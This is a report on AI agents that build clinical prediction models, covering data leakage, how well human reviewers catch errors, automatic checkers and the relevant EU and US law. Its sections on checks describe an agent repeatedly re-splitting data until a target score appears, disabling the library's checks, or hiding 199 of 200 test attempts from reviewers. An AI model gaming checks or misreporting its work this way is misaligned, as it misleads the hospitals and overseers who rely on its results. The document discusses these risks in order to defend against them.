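The final model compared well with PECARN, the rule that American emergency departments use most. At the chosen cut-offs, PECARN caught 94% of the brain injuries and wrongly flagged 44% of the other children, while the new model caught 91% and wrongly flagged 19%. A hospital might not accept three more missed injuries per hundred in return for fewer scans. The researchers also had to reconstruct PECARN's results from written notes, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

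#### Kidney injury after surgery

The second task was to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury within a week of general surgery. An anaesthetist, a clinical data analyst and two data scientists reviewed the models. The table gives the AUC on two sets of patients, the second from later in 2024.

| Round | What changed | Original period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
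| 2 | Added the type of surgery and more specific questions | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Added precise definitions and medicines | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The first model was poor because the default instructions limited the agent to facts about the patient. The group pointed out that the operation often matters more. Leaving it out was a human mistake, since the agent had followed its instructions.

The group objected to vague questions in the second model, such as whether the surgery was "high-risk", because two doctors could answer differently for the same patient. The third model included examples, such as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. The evidence is weak for Feng and colleagues' suggestion that the extra precision improved the model, because the AUC on later patients fell slightly and the agent was also encouraged to consider medicines in the same round.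 Clear definitions are still useful if doctors will answer the questions themselves.

At a cut-off that caught 92% of kidney injuries in the original period, even the final model wrongly flagged 69% of the patients who didn't develop one.

#### How much the review explains

Feng and colleagues argue that a fully automated process would have missed these problems. That is plausible for the problem with the transferred children, but the study didn't compare HACHI with an agent told to look for leaks and differences between sites. A good agent can easily calculate the AUC for each site if asked.

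The group also saw results on the held-out patients after every round, so the final AUC of 0.91 for head injuries may be slightly too high. Everyone involved worked with data from their own institution, and a different group might have missed the brain bleed or noticed something else.

### What guidance from analysts added

Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Indiana University tried to measure the value of human guidance in *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction*. They entered the healthcare part of a competition called AgentDS. The agent built a first model for each of three tasks, and the analysts then redirected it. The team doesn't name the language model the agent ran on.

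Two of the tasks used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances the share of cases a model finds against the share of its flags that are correct. The scores were averaged over the two possible outcomes.

| Task | Agent's first model | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days (F1) | 0.846 | 0.896 |
| Ready for discharge by day 11 (F1) | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Emergency costs over three years (average error) | $467 | $459 |

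Most of the improvement came from deciding what information to use, and less came from tuning the models, which agents do well. For readmission, the agent had used only the admission records, and the analysts told it to add patients' details and their history of emergency visits. For discharge, the agent proposed feeding ten days of raw pulse, temperature and blood pressure readings into a complex model. The analysts thought 1,000 patients were too few for that and had it calculate averages and trends instead, which raised the F1 score by 0.18.

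The researchers estimated the total contribution of human decisions at 0.065 on the F1 scale. This figure is rough because they reached it by undoing their own decisions, and the paper gives two different scores for the final discharge model, 0.73 and 0.785. The agent's first discharge model used only two columns, so much of the gain on that task came from using the rest of the data. The data were also artificial. Each task took the analysts 10 to 15 hours.

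In *AgentDS Technical Report*, the competition's organisers, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), ran three unaided agents on all 17 tasks, which covered six industries. All three agents used Claude Opus 4.7, and they would have come 9th, 10th and 11th among the 29 human teams.

It is unclear whether the comparison favours the agents or the human teams. The agents had ten minutes per task, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions. The organisers had also built the data so that standard methods would do badly. But teams scored zero for any task they skipped, which made it easier for an agent that attempted every task to finish above them. The teams could also use any AI tools, so their results don't measure what people would have achieved without AI.

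#### The length of a note

In the Indiana study, the most important feature in the final discharge model was the average length of the daily notes. The analysts took this as confirmation that the notes were worth including.

The group in San Francisco had found a similar pattern in the head injury notes and removed it. Note length might be a sign of how ill a patient is, since staff may write more when there is more to report. But it also depends on who is on duty and what form they fill in, so a new template could suddenly change every patient's prediction. In artificial data, it may reflect only how the organisers generated the notes. Involving people didn't guarantee that anyone would question the pattern. The San Francisco group included a practising emergency doctor, while the Indiana study's six authors all work in a department of biomedical engineering and informatics.

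### How well people spot errors

These reviewers were motivated specialists, and most of them knew they were looking for problems. An ordinary user has less reason to doubt an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment in which 16 people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help. In the cases where ChatGPT was wrong and the participant's final answer clearly agreed or disagreed with it, nine agreed and four disagreed. Participants were also slightly more confident when they agreed.

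The participants could then ask ChatGPT follow-up questions. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, and accuracy didn't measurably improve. A manager who asks an agent whether it is sure about its model may not learn much either, though the sample was small and the questions weren't about data.

More explanation doesn't necessarily help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, with an AI model's prediction to help them. Some also saw a language model's analyses of that prediction. The analyses didn't significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the AI.

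The closest experiment to the review of an agent's work is in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which studied how people judge a chatbot's statements about visits to an online shop. It opens with a real example, in which Google's Gemini reported that 31.3% of users in South Africa left after putting something in their basket but before starting to pay.

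The code shows that Gemini got 31.3% by subtracting the 36% of all mobile visitors from South Africa who went on to the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in their basket. Among the people who had filled a basket, about 47% left (31.3 out of 67.3). The calculation was correct, but a shop manager who couldn't read the code would probably have thought that only about a third of the people with something in their basket gave up.

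In the experiment, 90 people recruited online rated statements, some of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the statements, another could also see the code, and the third could also see a plain-language list of the steps and results behind each number. The group with the list rated the false statements as less accurate than either of the other groups did. In a separate experiment with 90 people and only true statements, people trusted the statements more with the list than with no explanation.

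Showing someone the code is a poor substitute for explaining what it did. The study measured ratings, not whether people could find and correct an error, and two of its authors work for a company that makes chatbot software. Its list of steps came from a system designed to record them, whereas an agent's own account of its work might leave out the step that went wrong.

A reviewer can also make the mistake of rejecting sound work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, counts needless doubts about a correct draft as "underreliance" and acceptance of a faulty one as "overreliance". A doctor who rejected every surprising feature would have thrown out the head injury question that turned out to make sense.

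Nobody seems to have done the most relevant experiment, which would be to plant errors in an agent-built readmission, crime or dropout model and see whether doctors, police analysts or school officials find them.

### Matching the reviewer to the fault

Until someone does, the best guide is who found which faults in the studies above and what they had to look at to find them.

| Fault | Who is likely to notice | What they need to see |
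|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | Anyone | The error message |
| Cases on a boundary are missing | Someone who reads code and knows the intended rule | The line that selects cases, and the number selected |
| The code departs from the plan | A statistician | The formula in the code, next to the plan |
| The data have too many rows | A data scientist | Row counts after each step |
| An effect runs the wrong way | A specialist in the field | The direction of each effect |
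| A feature gives away the outcome | A specialist in the field, then a data analyst | The list of features, then the original records |
| A definition is too vague | The staff who will apply it | The exact wording |
| The model fails at one site | A data scientist and someone who knows the sites | Results for each site |

A doctor can do a lot of this checking without reading any code if the model is simple enough. The brain bleed stood out because it was one of five questions. The Indiana team's readmission model combined five smaller models and had 850 features drawn from the wording of notes. A doctor could check the few most important features, but a leak further down the list would be easy to miss. A hospital without an available statistician could reasonably ask the agent for a short, readable model, even if its AUC is somewhat lower.

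But medical knowledge would not have revealed the 184 missing eyes, because nothing about the results looked medically wrong. Someone had to read the code and compare it with what the study was supposed to do. At the hospital predicting readmissions, a discharge nurse might see that "follow-up call completed" can't be known on the day a patient goes home, but would have no way of telling that the code had left out every patient who came back on exactly the thirtieth day.

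## Automatic checks on generated code

If a hospital has nobody who can read an agent's code, it can use software to look for some of the faults. A second language model can read the script, or an analysis program can trace how data moves through it. The hospital can also require the agent to use a library that stops when a step is out of order, and it can withhold the test data from the agent.

### A language model that reads the script

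The agent in *MLE-STAR*, built at Google and tested mainly with Gemini 2.0 Flash, has a leakage checker that works on every script before it runs:

1. A language model gets the script and copies out the part that prepares the data.
2. It answers whether validation or test records influence training.
3. If they do, it rewrites that part, and the agent puts the new version into the script.

In one example, the script filled in missing ages with the median age from the combined training and test data, a kind of leak that Roth found to be almost harmless. The corrected version calculated the median from the training data alone.

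In a more serious example, from a competition about passengers on a fictional spaceship, the agent ran without the checker and built a feature from the label. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%.

The spaceship result shows how much damage a leak can do, but it's weak evidence that the checker works. It comes from a single competition, and *MLE-STAR* doesn't report how many leaks the checker caught, missed or flagged by mistake. Measuring that would require planting known leaks in a few hundred scripts. A checker that runs on the same language model as the agent may miss the same errors.

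The same agent has a data-usage checker, which compares the first script with the task description and rewrites the script if it ignores some of the data. In a competition on the properties of materials, Gemini had loaded the main table but not the files that described each material's atomic structure. With the checker, the error fell by about 5%, from 0.0591 to 0.0559, though this result also comes from only one competition. In the Indiana study, a similar check might have helped the agent that tried to predict readmission from the admission records alone.

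In a hospital, though, the two checkers could together lead the agent to build a model that relies on information unavailable at the time of prediction. The data-usage checker is instructed to incorporate all the information provided. The leakage checker's instructions cover validation and test records but don't mention when staff fill in each column. If the table includes diagnosis codes assigned after discharge, the data-usage checker would direct the agent to use them, and the leakage checker would have no instruction to flag them. The obvious remedy is to tell both checkers when the prediction will be made, an instruction that worked for newer models in *LeakBench*.

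### Tracing data through the code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The tool that Yang and colleagues used to search public notebooks for leaks needs only the code, so a hospital could use it without showing anyone a patient's record. The tool sorts the operations in a program by what they do to rows:

- Converting pounds to kilograms treats each row separately, so it can't carry information from one patient to another.
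- Calculating an average combines rows, so it can.
- Oversampling copies rows or builds new ones from them, which makes a later random split unsafe.

The tool then finds the places where the program trains or evaluates a model, and traces the data used in each back to its source. It reports a leak if something calculated from the test rows reaches the training step, or if the training and test data share rows. It also warns if the program evaluates models repeatedly on the same data and has no other data for a final test.

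For example, the program that found patterns in random numbers selected columns using all the rows, and the tool can trace that selection to the training step.

#### What 92.9% accuracy means

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 100 random notebooks that they had labelled by hand. The tool could process 94 of them. It checked each one for three kinds of leak, and 262 of its 282 yes-or-no judgments (92.9%) were correct.

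That figure overstates how well the tool detects leaks, because most of the right answers were "no leak". There were 59 real leaks, so a tool that never reported anything would have been right 79% of the time. This tool found 40 of the 59 leaks, or 68%, and 40 of its 41 warnings were correct. A hospital should therefore take a warning seriously but rely much less on the absence of one.

People also find these leaks hard to spot. The researcher who labelled the notebooks got seven wrong at first. Across the collection, the step that caused a preparation leak was on average 293 lines away from the training step it affected. The tool took about three seconds per notebook.

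A warning doesn't show how much a leak matters. Scaling columns before the split was one of the most common causes of warnings, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments with notebooks from their collection, the leaks often made little or no difference to accuracy. The most frequent problem, found in 18.5% of notebooks, was repeated evaluation that left no independent test data. It was also one of the more harmful problems in Roth's measurements.

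#### What the tool misses

Because the tool has no information about what the data mean, it can't detect that a column is filled in after discharge, that two rows belong to the same patient or that rows should be split by date. It also recognises only a few common libraries, and this limit accounted for 6 of the 19 leaks it missed. It can also miss a leak if the code saves data to a file and loads them again.

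A bigger problem with agents is that the tool can analyse only the code it's given. An agent might try 200 models on the test data, delete 199 of them and hand over a script that evaluates one model once, and the tool would find nothing wrong with it. The hospital would need the full log of the agent's attempts as well as the final program.

Later tools are easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) is an add-on for a popular Python code editor that applies the original tool's method and suggests corrections. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) works with notebooks and uses a language model to propose some of the corrections. Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban developed a separate method that labels data as training or test and follows the labels through the code. According to Roth, 93% of that method's warnings on 2,111 Kaggle notebooks were correct. The original tool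 was tested on notebooks from 2021, so its accuracy may differ on scripts written by agents.

### A library that stops invalid steps

Static analysis finds a leak after someone has written the code, but a library can make the leaking step fail when the code runs. Many libraries offer an optional way to bundle data preparation with training so that the preparation learns only from training rows. Yang and colleagues found this bundling in only 5.5% of notebooks, and 18% of those still had a preparation leak, often because some of the preparation happened outside the bundle.

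Roth proposes a stricter system, which he calls a grammar, with versions for Python and R. It has eight operations:

| Operation | What it does | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| `split` | Divides records into training, validation and test data | Any table |
| `cv` | Sets up cross-validation | Training data, with or without validation data |
| `prepare` | Fills gaps, scales and encodes columns | Training or validation data |
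| `fit` | Trains a model | Training or validation data |
| `predict` | Applies a model | Any records |
| `evaluate` | Scores a model, as often as the user likes | Training or validation data |
| `explain` | Shows which features matter | A trained model |
| `assess` | Gives the final score | Test data, once |

When `split` divides a table, it calculates a fingerprint from the contents of each part and stores the fingerprints in a register. The other operations that handle training, validation or test data look up the fingerprint before they run. If the agent passes `fit` test data or data that never went through `split`, the program stops with an error.

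The program below uses the Python library scikit-learn. It runs without errors or warnings, but it's wrong because it compares two models on the test data.

```python
train, test = train_test_split(patients)
for kind in [LogisticRegression, RandomForestClassifier]:
    model = kind().fit(train[features], train["readmitted"])
    risk = model.predict_proba(test[features])[:, 1]
    print(kind.__name__, roc_auc_score(test["readmitted"], risk))
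```

With two models the luck is small, but an agent can put 200 in the same loop. In Roth's library, the accepted version compares the models on the validation data. If the random forest (`rf`) wins, the program trains it again on the training and validation data together (`dev`) and uses the test data once:

```python
parts = ml.split(patients, target="readmitted", seed=1)
for kind in ["logistic", "rf"]:
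    model = ml.fit(parts.train, "readmitted", algorithm=kind, seed=1)
    print(kind, ml.evaluate(model, parts.valid)["roc_auc"])

final = ml.fit(parts.dev, "readmitted", algorithm="rf", seed=1)
print(ml.assess(final, test=parts.test))
```

A second call to `assess` with the same test data fails, even for a different model.

#### Ways around the rules

Roth acknowledges several gaps. The register lasts for one session, so restarting the program clears it. Within a session, the agent can split the same patients again with a different random seed, which produces new test data that the library treats as unused. An agent told to reach an AUC of 0.80 could repeat this until a split happened to produce that score. The fingerprinting misses some unusual column types without warning. The library counts how often the agent uses the validation data but doesn't limit that use. A user can also switch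 the checks off with one setting, and an agent that can write any Python code can use another library instead.

The library can't detect a feature that encodes the outcome under another name, such as the date of an exit interview in a dropout model. It also accepts a feature calculated from the label before the call to `split`, because `split` takes any table. This seems to weaken one of the library's main guarantees. Roth says the library rejects feature selection done on all the rows before the split, but it would probably accept the random-number program's table if the program chose its 25 columns with other software and then passed the smaller table to `split`.

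Some of the protection depends on the user knowing which version of `split` to ask for. One version keeps all of a patient's stays together, and another keeps the data in date order. If the agent uses the ordinary version on hospital stays, the library won't show a warning.

Nobody has tested whether the library reduces leaks in practice. Roth, who distributes it, suggests an experiment in which 25 students write code with the library and 25 use scikit-learn. He accepts that his system could be correct and still make no difference to what people write. The same experiment with agents instead of students would be easy to run and more relevant to a hospital.

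### Test data that the agent never has

The simplest protection does not require analysing the code. Before the agent starts, someone else removes a group of patients' records from the table and keeps them. That person later runs the finished program on those records and calculates the score. Yang and colleagues recommend this when an outside team builds a model under contract, because the team may want its results to look good. A similar concern applies to an agent that searches for the highest score.

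The agent can't leak information from records it doesn't have. It might average over all its rows, duplicate patient records before splitting the data or try 200 models, but none of this can inflate the score on the withheld patients. Withholding records also works with any library or programming language and doesn't depend on the agent's good faith. In the random-number example, the model would score no better than chance on the withheld rows.

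A hospital shouldn't use a model that scores low on this check, but the score doesn't identify the fault, as the other checks can. Somebody still has to find the line of code responsible. Static analysis or a language model's review can help with that, and both take little effort to run before this check.

Yang and colleagues point out that the person who holds the data must also understand the records well enough to split them properly, which for a hospital means keeping all of a patient's stays in the same set. They should run the model on their own computers, because sending the records to the developer would reveal them. They also can't keep reporting scores while the agent improves the model, since the withheld data would gradually turn into validation data. Roth describes a method called Thresholdout, which allows repeated use of the withheld data but limits how much the answers can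 reveal in total.

A hospital should withhold whole test records, not just the outcomes, so that they cannot influence data preparation. Kaggle often gives competitors the test records without the labels. In two such competitions, Yang and colleagues found that about 56% of the notebooks they checked let the test records influence this step.

The method can still pass a bad model. If the withheld records come from the same finished table, they will include the diagnosis codes that staff added after discharge, and a model that depends on those codes will score well. Whoever holds the data could prevent this by restoring each record to its contents on the day of prediction, if the hospital's system keeps that history. The method also won't detect a poor label, such as health spending.

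### Agents that ask about the data

These checks all guard against the agent, but some agents for health data have checks of their own. *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (Saveliev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CliMB-DC as a tool for people who can't program. The tool prompts the user about problems in the data while it works.

The same language model acts as both coordinator and worker. The coordinator reviews the results so far and plans the next steps, and the worker writes and runs the code. If a step goes badly, the coordinator returns to an earlier version of the data and changes the plan. For example, if deleting patients with missing values leaves fewer than 50 patients, the coordinator can restore the deleted records and estimate the missing values instead.

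CliMB-DC prompts the user to explain what certain columns mean and to decide whether to drop a feature and how to handle several rows for one patient. The researchers decided against a search guided by the model's score because a data leak raises that score, so the search would favour models with leaks.

Saveliev and colleagues compared it with three other agents on patient data, with five runs each. In a lung cancer dataset, some columns revealed the outcome, including one for the time until the patient developed lung cancer. The table shows the concordance, the measure used in the eye study.

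| Agent | Runs | Concordance | Leak in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliMB-DC | 5 of 5 | 0.848 | No |
| CliMB-DC without the coordinator | 5 of 5 | 0.871 | Yes |
| LAMBDA | 2 of 5 | 0.689 | No |
| LAMBDA | 3 of 5 | 0.887 | Yes |
| Data Interpreter | 5 of 5 | 0.625 | Yes |
| Data Interpreter, leaking columns excluded | 4 of 5 | 0.738 | No |
| Data Interpreter, leaking columns excluded | 1 of 5 | 0.995 | Yes, reintroduced |

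The fourth agent, OpenHands, also missed the leak in every run. Someone choosing a run by score would have picked the one in which Data Interpreter brought the leak back after a person had removed it.

Another dataset, on the liver disease PBC, had several rows for each patient. CliMB-DC combined each patient's rows in all five runs, and none of the other agents did. Its concordance was 0.953, high enough that a reviewer should ask which visits went into each patient's row, because blood tests from the weeks before a death would make the death easy to predict. Saveliev and colleagues say the system kept the timing consistent and avoided leaks.

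The third task had no leak. The agents built a model of prostate cancer deaths from American records and tested it on British ones. CliMB-DC had an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.765 without its coordinator and 0.726 to 0.729 for the other three agents. The coordinator seems to have mattered mainly when the data had a problem to notice.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because CliMB-DC had an expert to answer its questions. In the lung cancer task, the expert's feedback led it to remove the leaking columns. Saveliev and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on the user's expertise. A manager who didn't know when staff filled in a leaking column could tell the system to keep it. Even so, asking the user is an improvement on AIDE's design, which doesn't include any questions to the user.

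### Agents that report uncertainty

*AutoHealth* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of five agents that explore the data, design a model, write the code, report on the result and coordinate the work. The system also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so that a doctor can tell which ones need review.

In one task, AutoHealth built a model that used recordings of coughs and vowel sounds, along with symptoms and medical history, to classify people as healthy, diseased or chronically ill. AutoHealth trained three versions of the model and used them together to estimate uncertainty. The F1 score, averaged over the three groups, was 0.838. When the model gave no answer for the 20% of people it was least certain about, the score for the rest rose to 0.928. A clinic could have a doctor assess those people instead.

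Xia and colleagues tested AutoHealth on 17 health tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the default language model. AutoHealth and Claude Code, a general coding agent, both produced a model and an uncertainty estimate every time. Two other data science agents, DS-Agent and AutoML-Agent, had success rates of 24% and 32%, counting half credit for producing only a model or only an estimate. AutoHealth's average scores were 29% higher than Claude Code's for prediction and 50% higher for uncertainty estimation. However, the researchers ran each system three times and reported its best result, while a hospital would probably run it once.

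An uncertainty estimate may not reveal a faulty pipeline. Suppose all three versions of a readmission model use a column that staff fill in only when a patient comes back. The versions will agree, so their predictions will appear highly certain in the report. The same could happen if all three are trained on a poor label.

AutoHealth has a step meant to catch leaks, in which a model that can read images examines the charts, results and logs. Removing this step lowered the average uncertainty score on five tasks from 0.819 to 0.650, which shows that the step is useful for estimating uncertainty. The experiment didn't measure how many leaks the step found.

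### Which faults each check can catch

Nobody seems to have tried all four kinds of check on the same set of faulty pipelines, so the table below shows what each could catch, judging by how it works. "Possibly" means the result depends on the language model and its instructions.

In the last three rows, neither the code nor the table contains the missing information. A language model might output a warning that such gaps are common, but it couldn't identify the wrong entries. Someone would have to get the information from another hospital, a survey of residents or the nurses who made the calls.

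| Fault | Language model reads the script | Static analysis | Roth's library | Test data held by someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rows influence data preparation | Possibly | Usually | Yes, unless it happens before `split` | Yes |
| The agent reports the best of many test scores | Possibly | Only if every attempt is in the file | Yes, for one split in one session | Yes |
| The same patient is in the training and test data | Possibly | No | Only with the version of `split` that keeps patients together | Yes, if the holder separates patients |
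| A feature is recorded after the outcome | Possibly, if told the time of prediction | No | No | Only if the records show what was known at that time |
| The code leaves out patients who return on day 30 | Possibly, if given the written rule | No | No | Only if the holder applies the rule independently |
| Spending stands in for illness | Possibly, if told the purpose | No | No | No |
| A patient was readmitted elsewhere, but the table says she wasn't | No | No | No | No |
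| Residents of one district stopped reporting crimes | No | No | No | No |
| Nurses' calls prevented readmissions, but no column records the calls | No | No | No | No |

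## Which laws apply to a model an agent has built

In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, most of the legal responsibility for a model built by an agent falls on the organisation that has it built and uses it. The agent can't have legal duties, and the company that sells the agent usually doesn't decide what the model is for. Several of the laws that assign this responsibility also exempt organisations from outside review of models they build for their own use, so a hospital can be fully responsible for a model that no outsider has examined.

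### Who is the provider under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI system. Article 3 defines this as a person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a police force that has an agent build a model and starts using it is the provider. It is also the "deployer", the Act's term for the organisation that uses a system. The force might argue that it hasn't put the model into service "under its own name" if the script carries no name, but a court would be unlikely to let it avoid a provider's duties that way.

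The law is less clear about the company behind the agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the amended Article 25, anyone who supplies tools or AI models that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs. The article doesn't settle whether an agent is "used in" a system if it only wrote the script, which can run for years without it. Free open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even if anyone can download them.

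If a hospital asks a general chatbot to rate each patient instead of using the script, the chatbot itself is the system that makes the predictions, and the hospital can become its provider by giving it a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's maker would then have to share documentation and known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A line in the terms of use may be enough to specify this.

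### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The Omnibus postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, but not the bans.

| Date | What applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the banned uses, and a duty to support staff in learning about AI | Rating people's risk of committing a crime from a profile alone |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including education and policing | A university's admissions model, or a reoffending score |
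| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices | An X-ray model sold to hospitals |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | An admissions model that a public university has used since 2026 |

A high-risk system already in use when the duties start is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. A public university could start using an unreviewed admissions model today and have more than three and a half years to comply. If an agent rebuilds the model every summer with new features, that could well count as a significant change, but the Omnibus does not specify how large a change has to be.

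#### Policing

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It is therefore already illegal for a police analyst to have an agent rank everyone in a city by their chance of committing a violent crime, using age, address, job and family. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, while each country decides whether and how much to fine its public authorities.

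The exception covers systems that support a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. For example, a detective with fingerprints from a burglary could use a model to help judge whether a suspect was involved. The analyst's ranking doesn't qualify because it doesn't start from a crime.

The word "solely" is likely to cause the most dispute. Annex III allows systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, but classes them as high-risk. If the analyst adds past convictions, the force could argue that the model is no longer banned. The force would have a weaker argument if it relied on an officer approving each score, since approval doesn't change what the score is based on.

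Forecasts of where crime will occur mostly fall outside both categories. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which aren't binding, treat predictions about locations as outside the ban in principle, and Annex III doesn't list them. A burglary forecast like PredPol's may therefore face no specific duties under the Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Software that repeatedly sends patrols to the same district can create this kind of feedback loop, but the duty probably wouldn't apply to it.

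#### Education

Annex III covers systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests. It doesn't mention predicting who will drop out. A school that uses dropout scores to move students to an easier course is probably covered, because the scores help decide their level of education. If the school only offers tutoring to students with high dropout scores, it can argue that it isn't evaluating what they have learned.

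A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a listed use poses no significant risk. It cannot do this if the system profiles people, as one that gives each student a dropout score does. Forecasting how many students will drop out of a school might not count as profiling, which gives officials a small legal reason to prefer the school-level approach that worked about as well in Wisconsin.

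#### Data, documents and oversight

Several of the high-risk duties concern faults that agents introduce or overlook. Once these duties apply, Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Having to state the assumption that spending measures illness might well have led a developer to reconsider it. The training, validation and test data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible.

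Article 11 requires technical documentation, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, before the system goes into service. Small companies may use a simplified form. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most of the systems in Annex III.

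None of this guarantees that a competent person reads the code. For policing and education, the provider assesses its own compliance and can have the agent write the documents. In the eye study, the agent's code used a variable that its plan had ruled out, so documentation based on the plan would have looked complete but been wrong.

The Omnibus does make it easier to check for bias. Since July 2026, Article 4a has let providers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for and correct serious bias if other data won't do. They must delete the data afterwards and must not let "other parties" receive or access it. A hospital that sends a column on ethnicity to an agent on another company's servers might break that second condition, depending on whether a contractor acting on the hospital's instructions counts as another party. Running the agent on the hospital's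 own computers would avoid the question.

### Devices that European hospitals make for themselves

EU law counts software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as predicting disease or its course. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Because it requires this assessment, it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

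Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without an independent assessment. A table in the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), as Hogan Lovells reproduces it, shows that these in-house devices also don't meet the AI Act's conditions for high-risk medical products. An in-house model could still be high-risk because of its use. The AI Act's Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care.

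The in-house route has conditions:

- The hospital must make and use the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It must explain why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs well enough.
- It must document the design, the intended purpose and the performance data.
- It must publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use.
- It can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

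The device must also meet the Regulation's general safety requirements, which for software include verification and validation. These requirements already apply, and they are the closest EU law comes to requiring a competent check of an in-house model. A hospital that doesn't meet the conditions for the exemption must follow the ordinary rules for manufacturers.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a patient harmed by a defective model could claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive covers products first put into use after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts someone who develops a product for their own use as its manufacturer. It is less certain how the directive applies to a public hospital that isn't acting commercially.

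### When prediction software is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that isn't binding, the agency explains how it interprets them:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
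2. It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The melanoma and X-ray models fail the first condition. Models built from ordinary records are harder to classify, but the FDA's examples help.

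| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours from the same information | Regulates it as a device |
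| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Regulates it as a device |
| Detects sepsis and raises an alarm | Regulates it as a device |

The first two rows apply only to software that meets all the other conditions. Urgency accounts for much of the difference, because a doctor who has only minutes to act can't review how a model reached its answer.

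The fourth condition is a particular problem for unreviewed code. The FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain description of how the developers built and validated the software, which data they used and how it performed. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA treats it as a device, partly because clinicians aren't told whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced a recommendation. A doctor who has never read an agent's code would struggle to answer either question. She could ask the agent, but the FDA doesn't check such descriptions in advance for exempt software, so a mistake in the agent's account could go unnoticed.

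Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental move towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA issued the guidance on 6 January without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA published a corrected version on 29 January.

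#### Doctors and hospitals as manufacturers

In its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), the FDA concentrates on device software that could endanger patients if it failed. Under the policy, someone who specifies a medical app and hires a developer to build it for sale is the manufacturer, not the developer. By analogy, whoever asked an agent to build a model would be responsible for it, rather than the agent or its maker.

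The FDA generally doesn't intend to regulate licensed practitioners who create medical apps only for their own practice. According to the National Law Review, which described the original version of the policy, this can include use by other doctors in the same group practice. It is much less clear whether a hospital with 400 doctors can rely on the policy.

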